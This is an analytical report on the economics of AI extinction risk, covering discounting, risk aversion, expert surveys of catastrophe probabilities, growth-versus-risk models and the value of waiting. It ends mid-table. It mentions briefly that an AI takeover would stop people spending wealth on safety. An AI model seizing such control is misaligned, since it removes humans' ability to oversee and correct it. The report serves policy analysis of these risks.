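Suppose that welfare and population stay constant, the planner doesn't discount, and the background hazard is λ. The future is then worth 1/λ years of today's welfare. If humanity faces a 20 percent chance of extinction every century, the future is worth about 450 years of today's welfare, and lowering the one-off risk from AI by one percentage point is worth 4.5 years. If the background risk is only 1 percent a century, the future is worth about 10,000 years, and the same reduction is worth 100 years.

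Greater danger doesn't make safety more valuable in this model, because there is more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to protect. A policy that removed all extinction risk for the next hundred years would guarantee humanity those years, after which it would face the same prospects as it does now. The gain is 100 years of welfare whether the risk is 1 percent a century or 20 percent.

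Safety still has value. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so to them a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk is worth 0.4 years of humanity's welfare. Even with a background risk of 20 percent a century, counting future people makes it worth 11 times as much, though this is far less than the factor of millions or billions in some longtermist arguments.

The usual reply is that the risk may fall, perhaps because richer societies will spend more on safety or a well-designed AI will help control other dangers. If the background risk stays at 20 percent for one century and then drops to about 0.1 percent a century, reducing AI risk by one percentage point now is worth about 800 years of welfare instead of 4.5. If the background risk drops only to 5 percent a century, the same reduction in AI risk is worth about 16 years. The longtermist argument therefore depends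 on the background risk becoming very low and staying there.

No one has good evidence about extinction risks centuries from now. Growiec and Prettner think that natural dangers alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by perhaps a factor of 10 or 100. On those figures, the extinction risk from causes other than AI is already fairly low, and AI is the main threat. If AI also made nuclear and biological weapons easier to build or use, surviving its arrival would not be enough to secure a long future.

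The dispute matters mainly to planners who hardly discount. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a background risk of 20 percent a century lowers the value of the future only from 33 to 31 years of welfare. Someone who discounts that heavily already gives little weight to the distant future on ethical grounds, so humanity's chance of reaching it makes little difference to their valuation.

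## Risk aversion and disagreement about the probability of catastrophe

"Risk aversion" can mean three things in this literature. The first, and the only one in the standard model, is the curvature γ, which describes how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. This curvature sharply lowered the cutoffs for using AI. Second, a planner may dislike gambles over whole lives or whole futures, and prefer a fairly good future for certain to an even chance of a wonderful future or none at all. Third, people may have what economists call ambiguity aversion, meaning that they dislike not knowing the odds and prefer a known risk of 5 percent to one that could be either 1 or 9 percent.

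### When everyone dies at once

Jones concedes that his planner sees no difference between a tenth of the population dying and a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Some of the discomfort with this may come from concern for future people, since the survivors can still have descendants if only a tenth of humanity dies. A planner who counts later generations therefore considers the chance of extinction worse without any new kind of preference, while one who counts only people alive today needs such a preference to distinguish the two.

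A simple way to add risk aversion is to have the planner maximise the expected value of 1 − e^(−kx), where x is the total welfare of the future as a multiple of some benchmark, and k measures how much she dislikes gambles over whole futures. When k is close to zero, she behaves like the standard planner. As k rises, she gives less weight to improving an already good future and more to avoiding the worst outcome. Applying this to Jones's examples with γ = 2 gives the following results.

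| k | A 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of | Risk cutoff, 10% growth | Risk cutoff, 10% growth and mortality halved | Payment for a small cut in a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 10% of people | 4.9% | 29.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.8% | 16.3% | 1.7 times as much |
| 2 | 25% | 1.5% | 8.0% | 3 times as much |

The cutoff for an AI that lengthens lives falls the most in absolute terms. With k = 2, the planner would refuse it at a 10 percent risk, while the standard planner would accept a risk nearly three times as high. Once the full ten-year cost is counted, the effect on spending is smaller than it first appears. For a selfish public facing a 1 percent risk, the best budget is still zero at k = 1 and nearly 3 percent of GDP at k = 2.

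A planner with k = 2 would also rather let 24 percent of people die for certain than accept a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. That choice lowers each person's chance of survival from 90 percent to 76 percent, so everyone who cared only about their own life would object. This makes a high k hard to defend for a planner who is supposed to serve only people alive today.

A more cautious planner may pay less for safety. Money spent on safety comes out of today's consumption, which may be all that people ever get if the catastrophe happens, so a planner who dreads a short future has a reason to consume more now. This hardly matters when the risk is 1 percent, but at 50 percent a planner with k = 2 would pay about a quarter less for a small reduction in risk than the standard planner would.

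### Impatience or fear of collapse

Economists who want to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time often use recursive utility. The planner adds today's utility to the "certainty equivalent" of the future, which is the certain future she would find as good as the gamble she faces. One parameter governs how she trades consumption between years, and another governs how much a gamble lowers the certainty equivalent.

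Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, avoid the best-known version, by Epstein and Zin. A planner with those preferences may care when she learns something even if she can't act on it, and may turn down an option that would be at least as good in every case. They use what they call multiplicative preferences instead. If a collapse ends the world at some date, and S is the sum of all utility up to then, the planner values that history at

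(1 − e^(−εS)) / ε,

where ε (epsilon) measures her dislike of gambles over total welfare. She has no impatience at all, so a year of welfare counts the same whenever it comes.

This planner still discounts the future, because it may never arrive. If consumption and the hazard rate λ are constant, her discount rate is λ + εu, where u is yearly utility. A standard planner with impatience ρ has a discount rate of λ + ρ. If εu equals ρ, the two planners have the same discount rate and choose the same long-run savings, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at interest rates.

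The two planners put very different values on survival, however. Avoiding a collapse now is worth 1/(λ + ρ) years of welfare to the standard planner and 1/λ years to the other, which is 1 + ρ/λ times as much. With impatience (ρ) of 1 percent a year and a hazard (λ) of 0.1 percent a year, the values are 91 and 1,000 years. Bommier and his coauthors built a climate model in which greenhouse gases raise the hazard of collapse. Switching from standard to multiplicative preferences changed the recommended policy about as much as multiplying the hazard by 100.

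It would be easy to conclude that fear of catastrophe makes safety 11 or 100 times more valuable. But ε doesn't appear in 1/λ. A planner with no impatience and no dislike of gambles would value survival at 1/λ years as well, so the whole increase comes from dropping impatience. With a constant hazard, the fear of an early collapse and the wish to consume before it happens cancel out exactly. (In the table above they don't, because there the future is safe once the one-off risk has passed.)

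The result is more useful as a warning against choosing a discount rate to match market interest rates, as economists often do. The same interest rate could reflect impatience, which makes survival less valuable, or fear of collapse, which doesn't. Patience can make people willing to pay a lot to avoid extinction, even if their attitude to risk is ordinary. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner with ordinary preferences gives up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible, particularly if she discounts the future little and AI makes growth fast.

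### Not knowing the odds

An ambiguity-averse planner considers several possible sets of odds. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a mathematical paper that is not about AI risk, models such a planner making a sequence of decisions. She has a probability distribution over the possible odds. She calculates each plan's expected value under each set of odds, then applies a risk measure to the resulting distribution of expected values. If the risk measure is the average, she doesn't mind ambiguity. If it is the worst result, she plans for the worst case, as in much of the work on "robust" planning.

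Suppose an AI would raise growth to 10 percent, γ is 2, and the extinction risk is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent. The average risk is 4 percent, below the cutoff of 4.9 percent, so a planner who averages would use the AI. A worst-case planner would treat the risk as 7 percent and refuse. A planner doesn't need the worst-case rule to refuse, though. If she gave the higher estimate a weight of two thirds instead of a half, she would act as if the risk were 5 percent, which is still above the cutoff.

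All of this assumes that refusing AI is safe. Suppose the planner is also unsure whether the probability that a pandemic or war would kill everyone without AI is 0 or 10 percent, and suppose AI would remove this danger. The worst case is now a 10 percent chance of extinction if she refuses AI and 7 percent if she uses it, so the worst-case planner, just as cautious as before, now uses it. Whether robust planning favours stopping AI therefore depends heavily on which dangers the modeller includes.

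Planning for the worst case can raise or lower safety spending, depending on what the planner is unsure about. If she is unsure only about the size of the risk, it makes her spend more. If she is also unsure whether safety research works, the worst case is that it achieves nothing, and she should spend nothing, however large the risk. Jones's simulations include cases in which safety spending has no effect, so a planner who prepared for the worst of them would spend nothing on safety.

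### What researchers and forecasters believe

The ambiguity about AI is large. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and published its fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 responses (10 percent), and analysed 1,580 of them. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was about 18 percent, and a quarter of respondents gave at least 25 percent.

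Forecasters have answered a different question, about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's answers from May and June 2026, given separately for slow and rapid AI progress. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an earlier project in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned group were experts in the field, and the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts.

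| Respondents | Event | Median or group forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of human power, no date | 5% |
| 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of human power | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |
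| Concerned experts, among the 22 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, among the 22 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.12% |

In Jones's spending model, δ is the risk over roughly the next decade, which none of these figures measures. The main question to AI researchers has no deadline. Their 10 percent would roughly match his baseline if it were spread evenly over a century, but would justify a much larger budget if it all fell in the next ten years. The expert panel gives some idea of the timing, though for its less extreme event. Its median is 1 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050 if progress is rapid.

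Other surveys set a much lower bar for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A planner who used that 10 percent as the probability of extinction would be making a serious mistake.

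Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Their average answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. Selection could also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest AI Impacts survey, because these companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the sample.

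Wording can change the answers greatly. In the same survey, the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the median date for automating every occupation was 2098, even though the two questions sound almost alike. Answers to the extinction question seem less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the question gave similar results in 2023, so one odd phrase is unlikely to have produced the result, though the estimates could still be wrong even if respondents agree.

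Asking people for the probability of a danger may also make them seem more concerned about it than they are. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them. Only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Someone can consider a disaster fairly unlikely and worry more about everyday harms, so this is consistent with a median of 10 percent. But it suggests that many respondents hadn't thought much about the probability before a survey asked for it.

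More fundamentally, nobody can check these estimates against past cases. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Averaging experts' estimates doesn't remove each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in forecasts across all its questions, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

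### When only the average risk counts

A planner who maximises expected utility can ignore much of this disagreement if she faces a single choice. Suppose the risk is δ₁ or δ₂ with equal odds, and the future is worth V if humanity survives. Expected welfare is

½(1 − δ₁)V + ½(1 − δ₂)V = (1 − δ̄)V,

where δ̄ is the average of the two. A risk that could be zero or 20 percent is exactly as bad as a known risk of 10 percent.

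This makes the mean of a survey more relevant than the median. If the planner gave every researcher's answer equal weight, she would use the mean of 18 percent, not the median of 10 percent. She would then refuse if γ = 1.5, because the cutoff is about 10 percent, whereas the decision would be close if she used the median.

The mean depends mostly on the people who give high estimates. Averaging the two groups in the adversarial collaboration gives about 10 percent, and would still do so if the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.12 percent to 0.012 percent. Changing the weights has a much larger effect. If the planner gave the sceptics nine times as much weight as the concerned experts, her estimate would fall to about 2 percent. She can't derive these weights from economic theory, and the superforecasters' track record comes from questions with much nearer deadlines.

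The shortcut also requires V to be the same whoever is right. It may not be, since people who expect very powerful AI may expect both more danger and more benefit. The shortcut fails, too, for a hazard that lasts many years. If the hazard is known to be 1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. If it is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent a year, the chance is 57 percent, because humanity is certain to survive if the hazard is zero.

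### Why averaging the best budgets goes wrong

Suppose one camp believes the risk without safety spending, δ₀, is zero, another believes it is 2 percent, and the planner finds both equally plausible. In Jones's 2025 paper, the best safety budget is 23.2 percent of GDP if the risk is 2 percent, and nothing if it is zero. If the camps compromised on the average of the two budgets, they would spend 11.6 percent.

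But a planner who must choose before knowing who is right should spend 15.8 percent. Jones's risk function can be written as

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αNx)].

The bracket doesn't depend on who is right about δ₀, so whatever she spends, the expected risk is the average δ₀, 1 percent, times the bracket. Her problem is identical to one with a known risk of 1 percent, for which Jones's answer is 15.8 percent. A planner who prepared for the worst case would spend 23.2 percent.

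Those figures use Jones's own accounting. If we count the full ten-year cost, averaging the best budgets can also give a budget that is too large. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 3 percent, the best budgets are zero and 2.7 percent of GDP, which average about 1.4 percent. But the planner should spend nothing, because the average risk of 2 percent is too low to justify even the first dollar.

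Replacing an uncertain quantity with its average works for δ₀, the removable fraction φ and the value of life, as long as the uncertainties are independent. It does not work for effectiveness, ξ, because the share of the removable risk that remains after spending, (1 − ξ)^(sT), is not linear in ξ.

Suppose, in Jones's accounting, that ξ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. At the average of 0.5, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP. Spending that much for ten years would leave 33 percent of the removable risk if ξ were 0.5, but 70 percent if it were 0.2 and 8 percent if it were 0.8, for an average of 39 percent. A planner who uses the average ξ therefore overestimates how much risk her spending will remove. Averaging the best budgets for the two values, 7.2 and 12.5 percent, gives about 10 percent, which is too low. To find the right budget, she has to average the remaining risk at each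 level of spending and then choose the best level, which is about 12 percent.

The same mistake is easy to make with Jones's simulations, where the best budget averages 8.1 percent of GDP. A planner who knew his ranges but not which draw was true, and who had ten years before the risk arrived, should spend about 12 percent on his accounting, but nothing once the full cost is counted. If the risk could be as high as 10 percent, she should spend about 6 percent of GDP a year even with the full cost counted. Spending nothing is best in about half of the draws, but she has to commit the money before she knows whether hers is one of them. This is less of a problem if she can learn more by waiting.

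## Whether faster growth raises or lowers total risk

A planner who waits to learn more about AI still faces dangers from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Jones's models of when to use AI leave these dangers out because they treat refusing the AI as safe. When they are included, faster technological progress can lower the total risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out the conditions for this in *Existential Risk and Growth*. The paper has changed a good deal since its first draft in 2019.

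The idea behind it comes from Jones's 2016 article *Life and Growth*. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so they should spend a rising share of their income on staying alive. In one model, inventors choose between ordinary and safety technologies, and they shift towards safety as society gets richer. In another, which resembles Russian roulette, each new technology raises consumption but might kill everyone. If γ is above 1, the planner in this model stops developing technology once people are rich enough.

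In September 2019, Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, applied the choice between ordinary and safety technology to the risk of extinction. He suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve humanity's chances in the long run. He allowed, however, that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a bigger economy is much more dangerous and research soon runs into diminishing returns. In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, he put the main point more boldly: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

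The 2024 versions, which Aschenbrenner wrote with Trammell, replace the inventors with a planner who gives up consumption for safety. The December 2024 version also covers risk from developing new technology, and in it they call the trade-off between growth and survival "typically illusory". In the version of 23 December 2025, they instead ask which growth rate minimises the risk, and claim that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". The newer claim is easier to defend, since a positive growth rate can still be lower than the current one.

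### Less time in danger

The first result concerns pure state risk, where the hazard rate λ depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard H is the hazard at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels:

H = ∫ λ(A) × (1 / speed of progress at A) dA.

Faster progress shortens the time at each level and leaves the hazard at that level unchanged, so it lowers H.

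Suppose technology has to pass through two risky levels before it reaches a safe one. The hazard is 0.2 percent a year at today's level and 1 percent a year at the next.

| | Normal speed | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Years at today's level | 50 | 25 |
| Years at the more dangerous level | 50 | 25 |
| Cumulative hazard | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Chance of surviving both levels | 55% | 74% |
| Chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years | 10% | 26% |

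Doubling the speed raises the chance of permanent survival from 55 to 74 percent. But the dangerous level also arrives sooner, so the chance of a catastrophe in the first 50 years rises from 10 to 26 percent. People alive at the time could easily conclude that faster progress was a mistake. The chance of surviving to a given year is higher with faster progress only after year 70.

Stopping at today's level is safer than normal progress for 300 years and safer than fast progress for 150. Beyond those periods it is worse, because the danger never ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare stagnation to sending the world back to 1924 again and again. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to relive the last century's nuclear standoffs each time, and sooner or later one would end badly.

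The result therefore matters most to someone who cares about the distant future. Suppose that yearly welfare is the same at every level of technology, and the planner discounts it at 2 percent a year. The future is then worth about 45 years of welfare if she halts technology at today's level, and about 43 if she lets it advance at either speed. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

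The argument also depends on there being a safe level. If the hazard never falls towards zero, extinction is certain at any pace of growth. If the hazard does fall, but so slowly that H is infinite, a permanent acceleration may make H finite and give humanity a chance of surviving.

### How risk can rise and then fall

The first model does not explain why advanced technology should become safe. The reason, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second result, is that richer societies will pay for safety even if every new technology makes the world more dangerous.

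Let A now be the consumption that technology would allow if people gave up nothing for safety, and let q be the fraction that they keep. Actual consumption is C = Aq, and the hazard rate is

λ = λ₀ A^κ q^η.

Each 1 percent of technological progress raises the hazard by κ (kappa) percent, and each 1 percent of consumption that people give up lowers it by about η (eta) percent. (The paper uses α, β and x for what this report calls κ, η and q.) People can give up consumption by spending on safety or by banning risky but profitable technology.

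Giving up the first 1 percent of consumption is worthwhile if it buys more than 1 percent of a year's consumption in extra safety each year. Let W be the value of humanity's future, measured in years of current consumption. The planner should then start paying for safety when

η × λ × W > 1.

In the December 2024 simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year, κ is 1 and η is 2. Today's hazard, λ, is 0.1 percent a year and W is about 210 years, so the product ηλW is about 0.4. At that level the planner gives up no consumption, and the hazard grows along with technology. After about 25 years, the hazard is nearly 0.2 percent, W is about 280 years and the product reaches 1. From then on, she gives up just enough consumption to keep the product at 1, which means that λ has to fall as W continues to rise.

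This rise and fall is called the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have described for pollution. Humanity's chance of surviving forever, counted from today, is about 65 percent. More than nine tenths of the cumulative hazard comes after the peak, because the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year. In the long run, people give up an ever larger share of their potential consumption for safety, so actual consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year while potential consumption grows by 2 percent.

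Faster growth lowers total risk here because society spends less time at each risky level, and because the prospect of a richer future makes survival more valuable, which justifies spending more on safety now.

### When permanent survival is possible

Once the planner starts spending on safety, λ equals 1/(ηW). Humanity's chances of survival then depend on how fast W grows, which depends on the curvature of the utility function.

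| Curvature | Value of the future in years of consumption (W) | Hazard rate | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ above 1 | grows exponentially | falls by a steady percentage each year | above zero |
| γ = 1 | grows in proportion to time | falls in proportion to 1/time | zero |
| γ below 1 | levels off | levels off above zero | zero |

When γ = 1, a catastrophe is certain even though the hazard approaches zero. The hazard falls like 1/time, so it adds the same amount to H every time the elapsed time doubles, and H grows without limit.

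Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider γ above 1 the realistic case and cite macroeconomic evidence for it, but the studies that Lashkari cites put γ below 1. With γ = 0.5 and the other numbers from the simulation, the hazard would settle at 0.5 percent a year, and humanity could then expect to last about 200 more years. If technology stopped at today's level, the hazard would stay at 0.1 percent a year, and humanity could expect to last about 1,000 more. Neither path leads to permanent survival, but growth would be the worse choice for anyone who wants humanity to last as long as possible.

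The hazard function must also meet certain conditions, most importantly that η is larger than κ. Society can then make itself safer by holding consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety. If η is smaller than κ, new dangers grow faster than the safety that the extra wealth can buy, and people could survive only if consumption fell towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that η is above 1, which gives safety spending diminishing returns.

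Growth also has to be fast enough. With the simulation's numbers, if technology grew as a power of time rather than exponentially, that power would have to be greater than 5.

### When progress itself is the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples of transition risk include a new virus that could escape from the laboratory that makes it and a new AI that could do damage as soon as someone switches it on. They model this risk by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta).

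If ζ is 1, doubling the speed of progress doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total risk of getting from one level of technology to another stays the same. Jones's roulette model and his models of AI work this way. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, so the total risk doubles. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk.

Slowing growth only delays the risks of later technologies, whereas stopping it for good avoids them.

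Safety policy complicates this, because faster progress gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety each year. Once she is spending on safety, acceleration lowers total transition risk as long as ζ is less than 1 + η/(γ − 1), a threshold of 5 in the simulation. Before she starts spending, the threshold is still 1, and in the simulation she doesn't start for another 25 years.

The higher threshold also depends on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for pathogens costs about the same whether two risky experiments happen together or one after the other, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety probably includes both kinds of measure. A general method for controlling AI could protect against many systems, but testers have to examine every new model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the model exaggerates this advantage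 of acceleration, and that it is "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

### The growth rate that minimises risk

With both kinds of risk present, slow progress leaves people too long among existing dangers, and fast progress may create too many new ones at once. A simple example, which is not from the paper, shows how the best speed depends on the mix. Take a stretch of progress that would last T years at today's speed, and let m be the actual speed as a multiple of today's. State risk contributes a hazard of λₛ a year. Transition risk contributes λₜ a year at today's speed, and this changes with m^ζ. The stretch takes T/m years, so

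H = (T/m) × (λₛ + λₜ m^ζ).

If ζ is above 1, H is lowest when

m^ζ = λₛ / [(ζ − 1)λₜ].

Suppose T is 50 years, ζ is 2, and the total hazard at today's speed is 0.25 percent a year. State risk makes up 0.20 percentage points of this in the first column below and 0.05 in the second, and transition risk makes up the rest.

| Speed of progress | Cumulative hazard, mostly state risk | Cumulative hazard, mostly transition risk |
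|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Today's | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Twice today's | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Four times today's | 0.125 | 0.41 |

The safest speed is twice today's in the first column and half today's in the second. A planner who knew only that the current hazard was 0.25 percent a year couldn't tell whether to speed up or slow down.

The safest growth rate is "typically positive" in that any state risk at all keeps it above zero, although transition risk can make it finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain this in passages of the December 2025 text quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog. In the example, the best speed approaches zero as λₛ does. As ζ falls towards 1, the best speed rises without limit, because at ζ = 1 going faster does not raise total transition risk, and every year saved avoids some state risk.

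Trammell and Aschenbrenner see a trade-off between consumption and survival only when growth exceeds the safest rate. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and lowers cumulative risk. But their claim is about the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. People who discount the future also care when it happens, so they may still face a trade-off below that rate. In the example with two levels, faster progress improved humanity's long-run chance of survival but more than doubled the risk over the first 50 years.

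2PM argues that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", a much stronger claim than the paper makes. Nothing in the model supports it. Slowing down lowers the risk whenever growth is above the safest rate, and nobody has shown that growth is at or below that rate.

### Does the argument apply to AI?

*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, applies the paper to AI directly. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the danger. This is correct if the danger comes from the years between the steps. If it comes from the steps themselves, going faster doesn't reduce their number and could make each one riskier. For example, a company that builds a new model every few months has less time to learn from the last one. That added risk would put ζ above 1, but Trammell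 and Aschenbrenner don't estimate ζ.

An AI company faces state risk, because its current models may do harm, and transition risk, because developing the next one may do harm too. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that slowing such a company prolongs the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. If safety research achieves nothing in the meantime, delay then only increases the total risk.

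In the December 2024 simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises humanity's chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, from 65 percent. If an AI brought about this leap, a 1.1 percent chance that it killed everyone on arrival would cancel the benefit. At a risk of 5 percent, the lower of the survey medians, the AI would have to advance technology by roughly 35 years to offset the risk, and at 10 percent by roughly 70. Even an AI that ended all other dangers at once would lower total risk only if its own risk was below 35 percent.

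These figures leave out the enjoyment people would get from being richer, and they are based on a current hazard of 0.1 percent a year. If the hazard is higher, a smaller leap would be enough.

In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the commenter riceissa asked why Aschenbrenner's graphs covered hundreds of years, when most people who worry about AI expect the matter to be settled within 20 to 100. Over the next century, faster growth seemed to raise the risk. The short horizon doesn't refute the argument about time spent in danger, because a faster-growing society would also reach safety sooner. It is a bigger problem for the argument about wealth. At 2 percent growth, consumption rises by less than half in 20 years, which is unlikely to greatly change how much people will pay for safety. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, people would be almost seven times as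 rich after 20 years, but the AI would already be in use by then.

In another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter doubted that rushing helps if the peak of the risk is very high, as it may be for AI. With pure state risk, a higher peak is a stronger reason to hurry if society has to pass through it anyway. The objection is stronger if people can stop before the peak or lower it. The commenter suggested lowering it by spending more on safety without slowing growth.

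### If safety keeps to its own timetable

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results hold only if every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. That condition is not met when companies invest heavily in AI capability and little in AI safety.

In the two-level example, faster growth raises total risk if safety depends on research that takes 100 years at any speed of progress. At normal speed, humanity still spends 50 years at each level and has a 55 percent chance of surviving. At double speed, it reaches the dangerous level after 25 years and stays there for 75. The cumulative hazard rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and the chance of survival falls to 45 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme case, in which safety improves on a fixed schedule and accelerating technology makes extinction certain when humanity might otherwise have survived.

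A participant in the 2019 discussion cited Wei Dai's argument that safe artificial general intelligence is harder to build than the unsafe kind. If the extra work can't be sped up, AI could fit this example well. If more capable AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, the original result holds again. The answer may depend on the kind of safety work. An AI can write and run tests quickly, but people may need years of experience with a system before they know how it fails.

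Accelerating AI also changes the order in which technologies arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that subsidising a risky technology won't necessarily lower the risk if it arrives earlier but the technologies that would make it safer do not. They think supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research.

### If governments don't choose well

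Real governments seem to spend far too little on safety, whereas the planner in the second model spends the right amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use Shulman and Thornley's figures to estimate how much safety spending reduces risk. On those figures, a budget of $400 billion, about 0.064 percent of world consumption over ten years, would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least a twentieth. This implies that η is at least 87, compared with 2 in the simulation.

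If η were 87 and everything else in the simulation were unchanged, the planner would give up about 3.5 percent of consumption today, which would cut the hazard by about 95 percent. Toby Ord estimates that explicit spending on reducing existential risk was around $100 million in 2020, or less than 0.001 percent of world consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true sacrifice, because it omits what people give up through regulation. Even so, either governments are very far from the best policy or η is much lower than 87. A much lower η is quite possible, since the estimate of 87 depends on Shulman and Thornley's assumed risk reduction and extends it to a budget more than 50 times larger.

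If η is that high, better policy would help far more than faster growth. Cutting today's hazard by 95 percent for ten years would remove about as much risk as the ten-year leap in technology, without requiring faster innovation.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails severely enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. Their argument applies to state risk, and they accept that for transition risk, acceleration can be harmful even under the best policy.

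Wealth might also fail to improve policy. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that rivalry can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that risk will fall with wealth only if humans stay in charge and coordinate. An AI takeover would violate the first condition, because people could no longer choose to spend their wealth on safety.

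Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that the current danger is temporary, but he doesn't accept it. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objects that consumption drives the risk in the 2020 model, whereas the most worrying real risks probably come from technology, so a society could limit its consumption and still be in danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to this criticism. The model answers part of it, because the hazard rises with technology at any given level of sacrifice. But it also assumes that a large enough sacrifice can bring the hazard of any technology arbitrarily close to zero. That seems reasonable for a polluting factory, which its owner can close, but more doubtful for an AI that anyone can copy, because a country could give up most of its consumption and still be at risk from what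 someone does elsewhere.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not regard their paper as a case against regulating AI. In their model, growth lowers the risk partly by bringing forward severe regulation. They advise people who care about survival to welcome technological progress in general and to support well-targeted safety measures that cost the wider economy little. Restricting the most dangerous AI research could meet that standard if most growth came from other technology or from safer kinds of AI. If nearly all future growth depended on that research, restricting it would slow technology as a whole, and would lower the risk only if growth was already above the safest rate.

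## Waiting to learn how dangerous the technology is

Restricting AI research also gives society time to find out how dangerous AI is. If the planner can learn more by waiting, using an AI immediately may be a mistake even when its expected benefits exceed its expected harm.

Environmental economists have studied the value of waiting in decisions about forests. A government that clears a forest for farmland can't get the forest back, but one that keeps it can still clear it later, after learning whether its plants have medical uses. The gain from keeping the choice open until more is known is called option value. The OECD guide *Quasi-option value* lists three conditions that must hold for waiting to have this value: the future is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse, and waiting brings new information.

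### A two-period example

Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Using it brings a net gain of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe, and a net loss of 30 in each if it is dangerous. Welfare in the second period counts 90 percent as much as welfare in the first. By the start of the second period, the planner will know whether the AI is dangerous, even if nobody has used it.

The expected gain from one period of use is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

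| Policy | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Never use the AI | 0 |
| Use it now, with no way to stop later | 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 |
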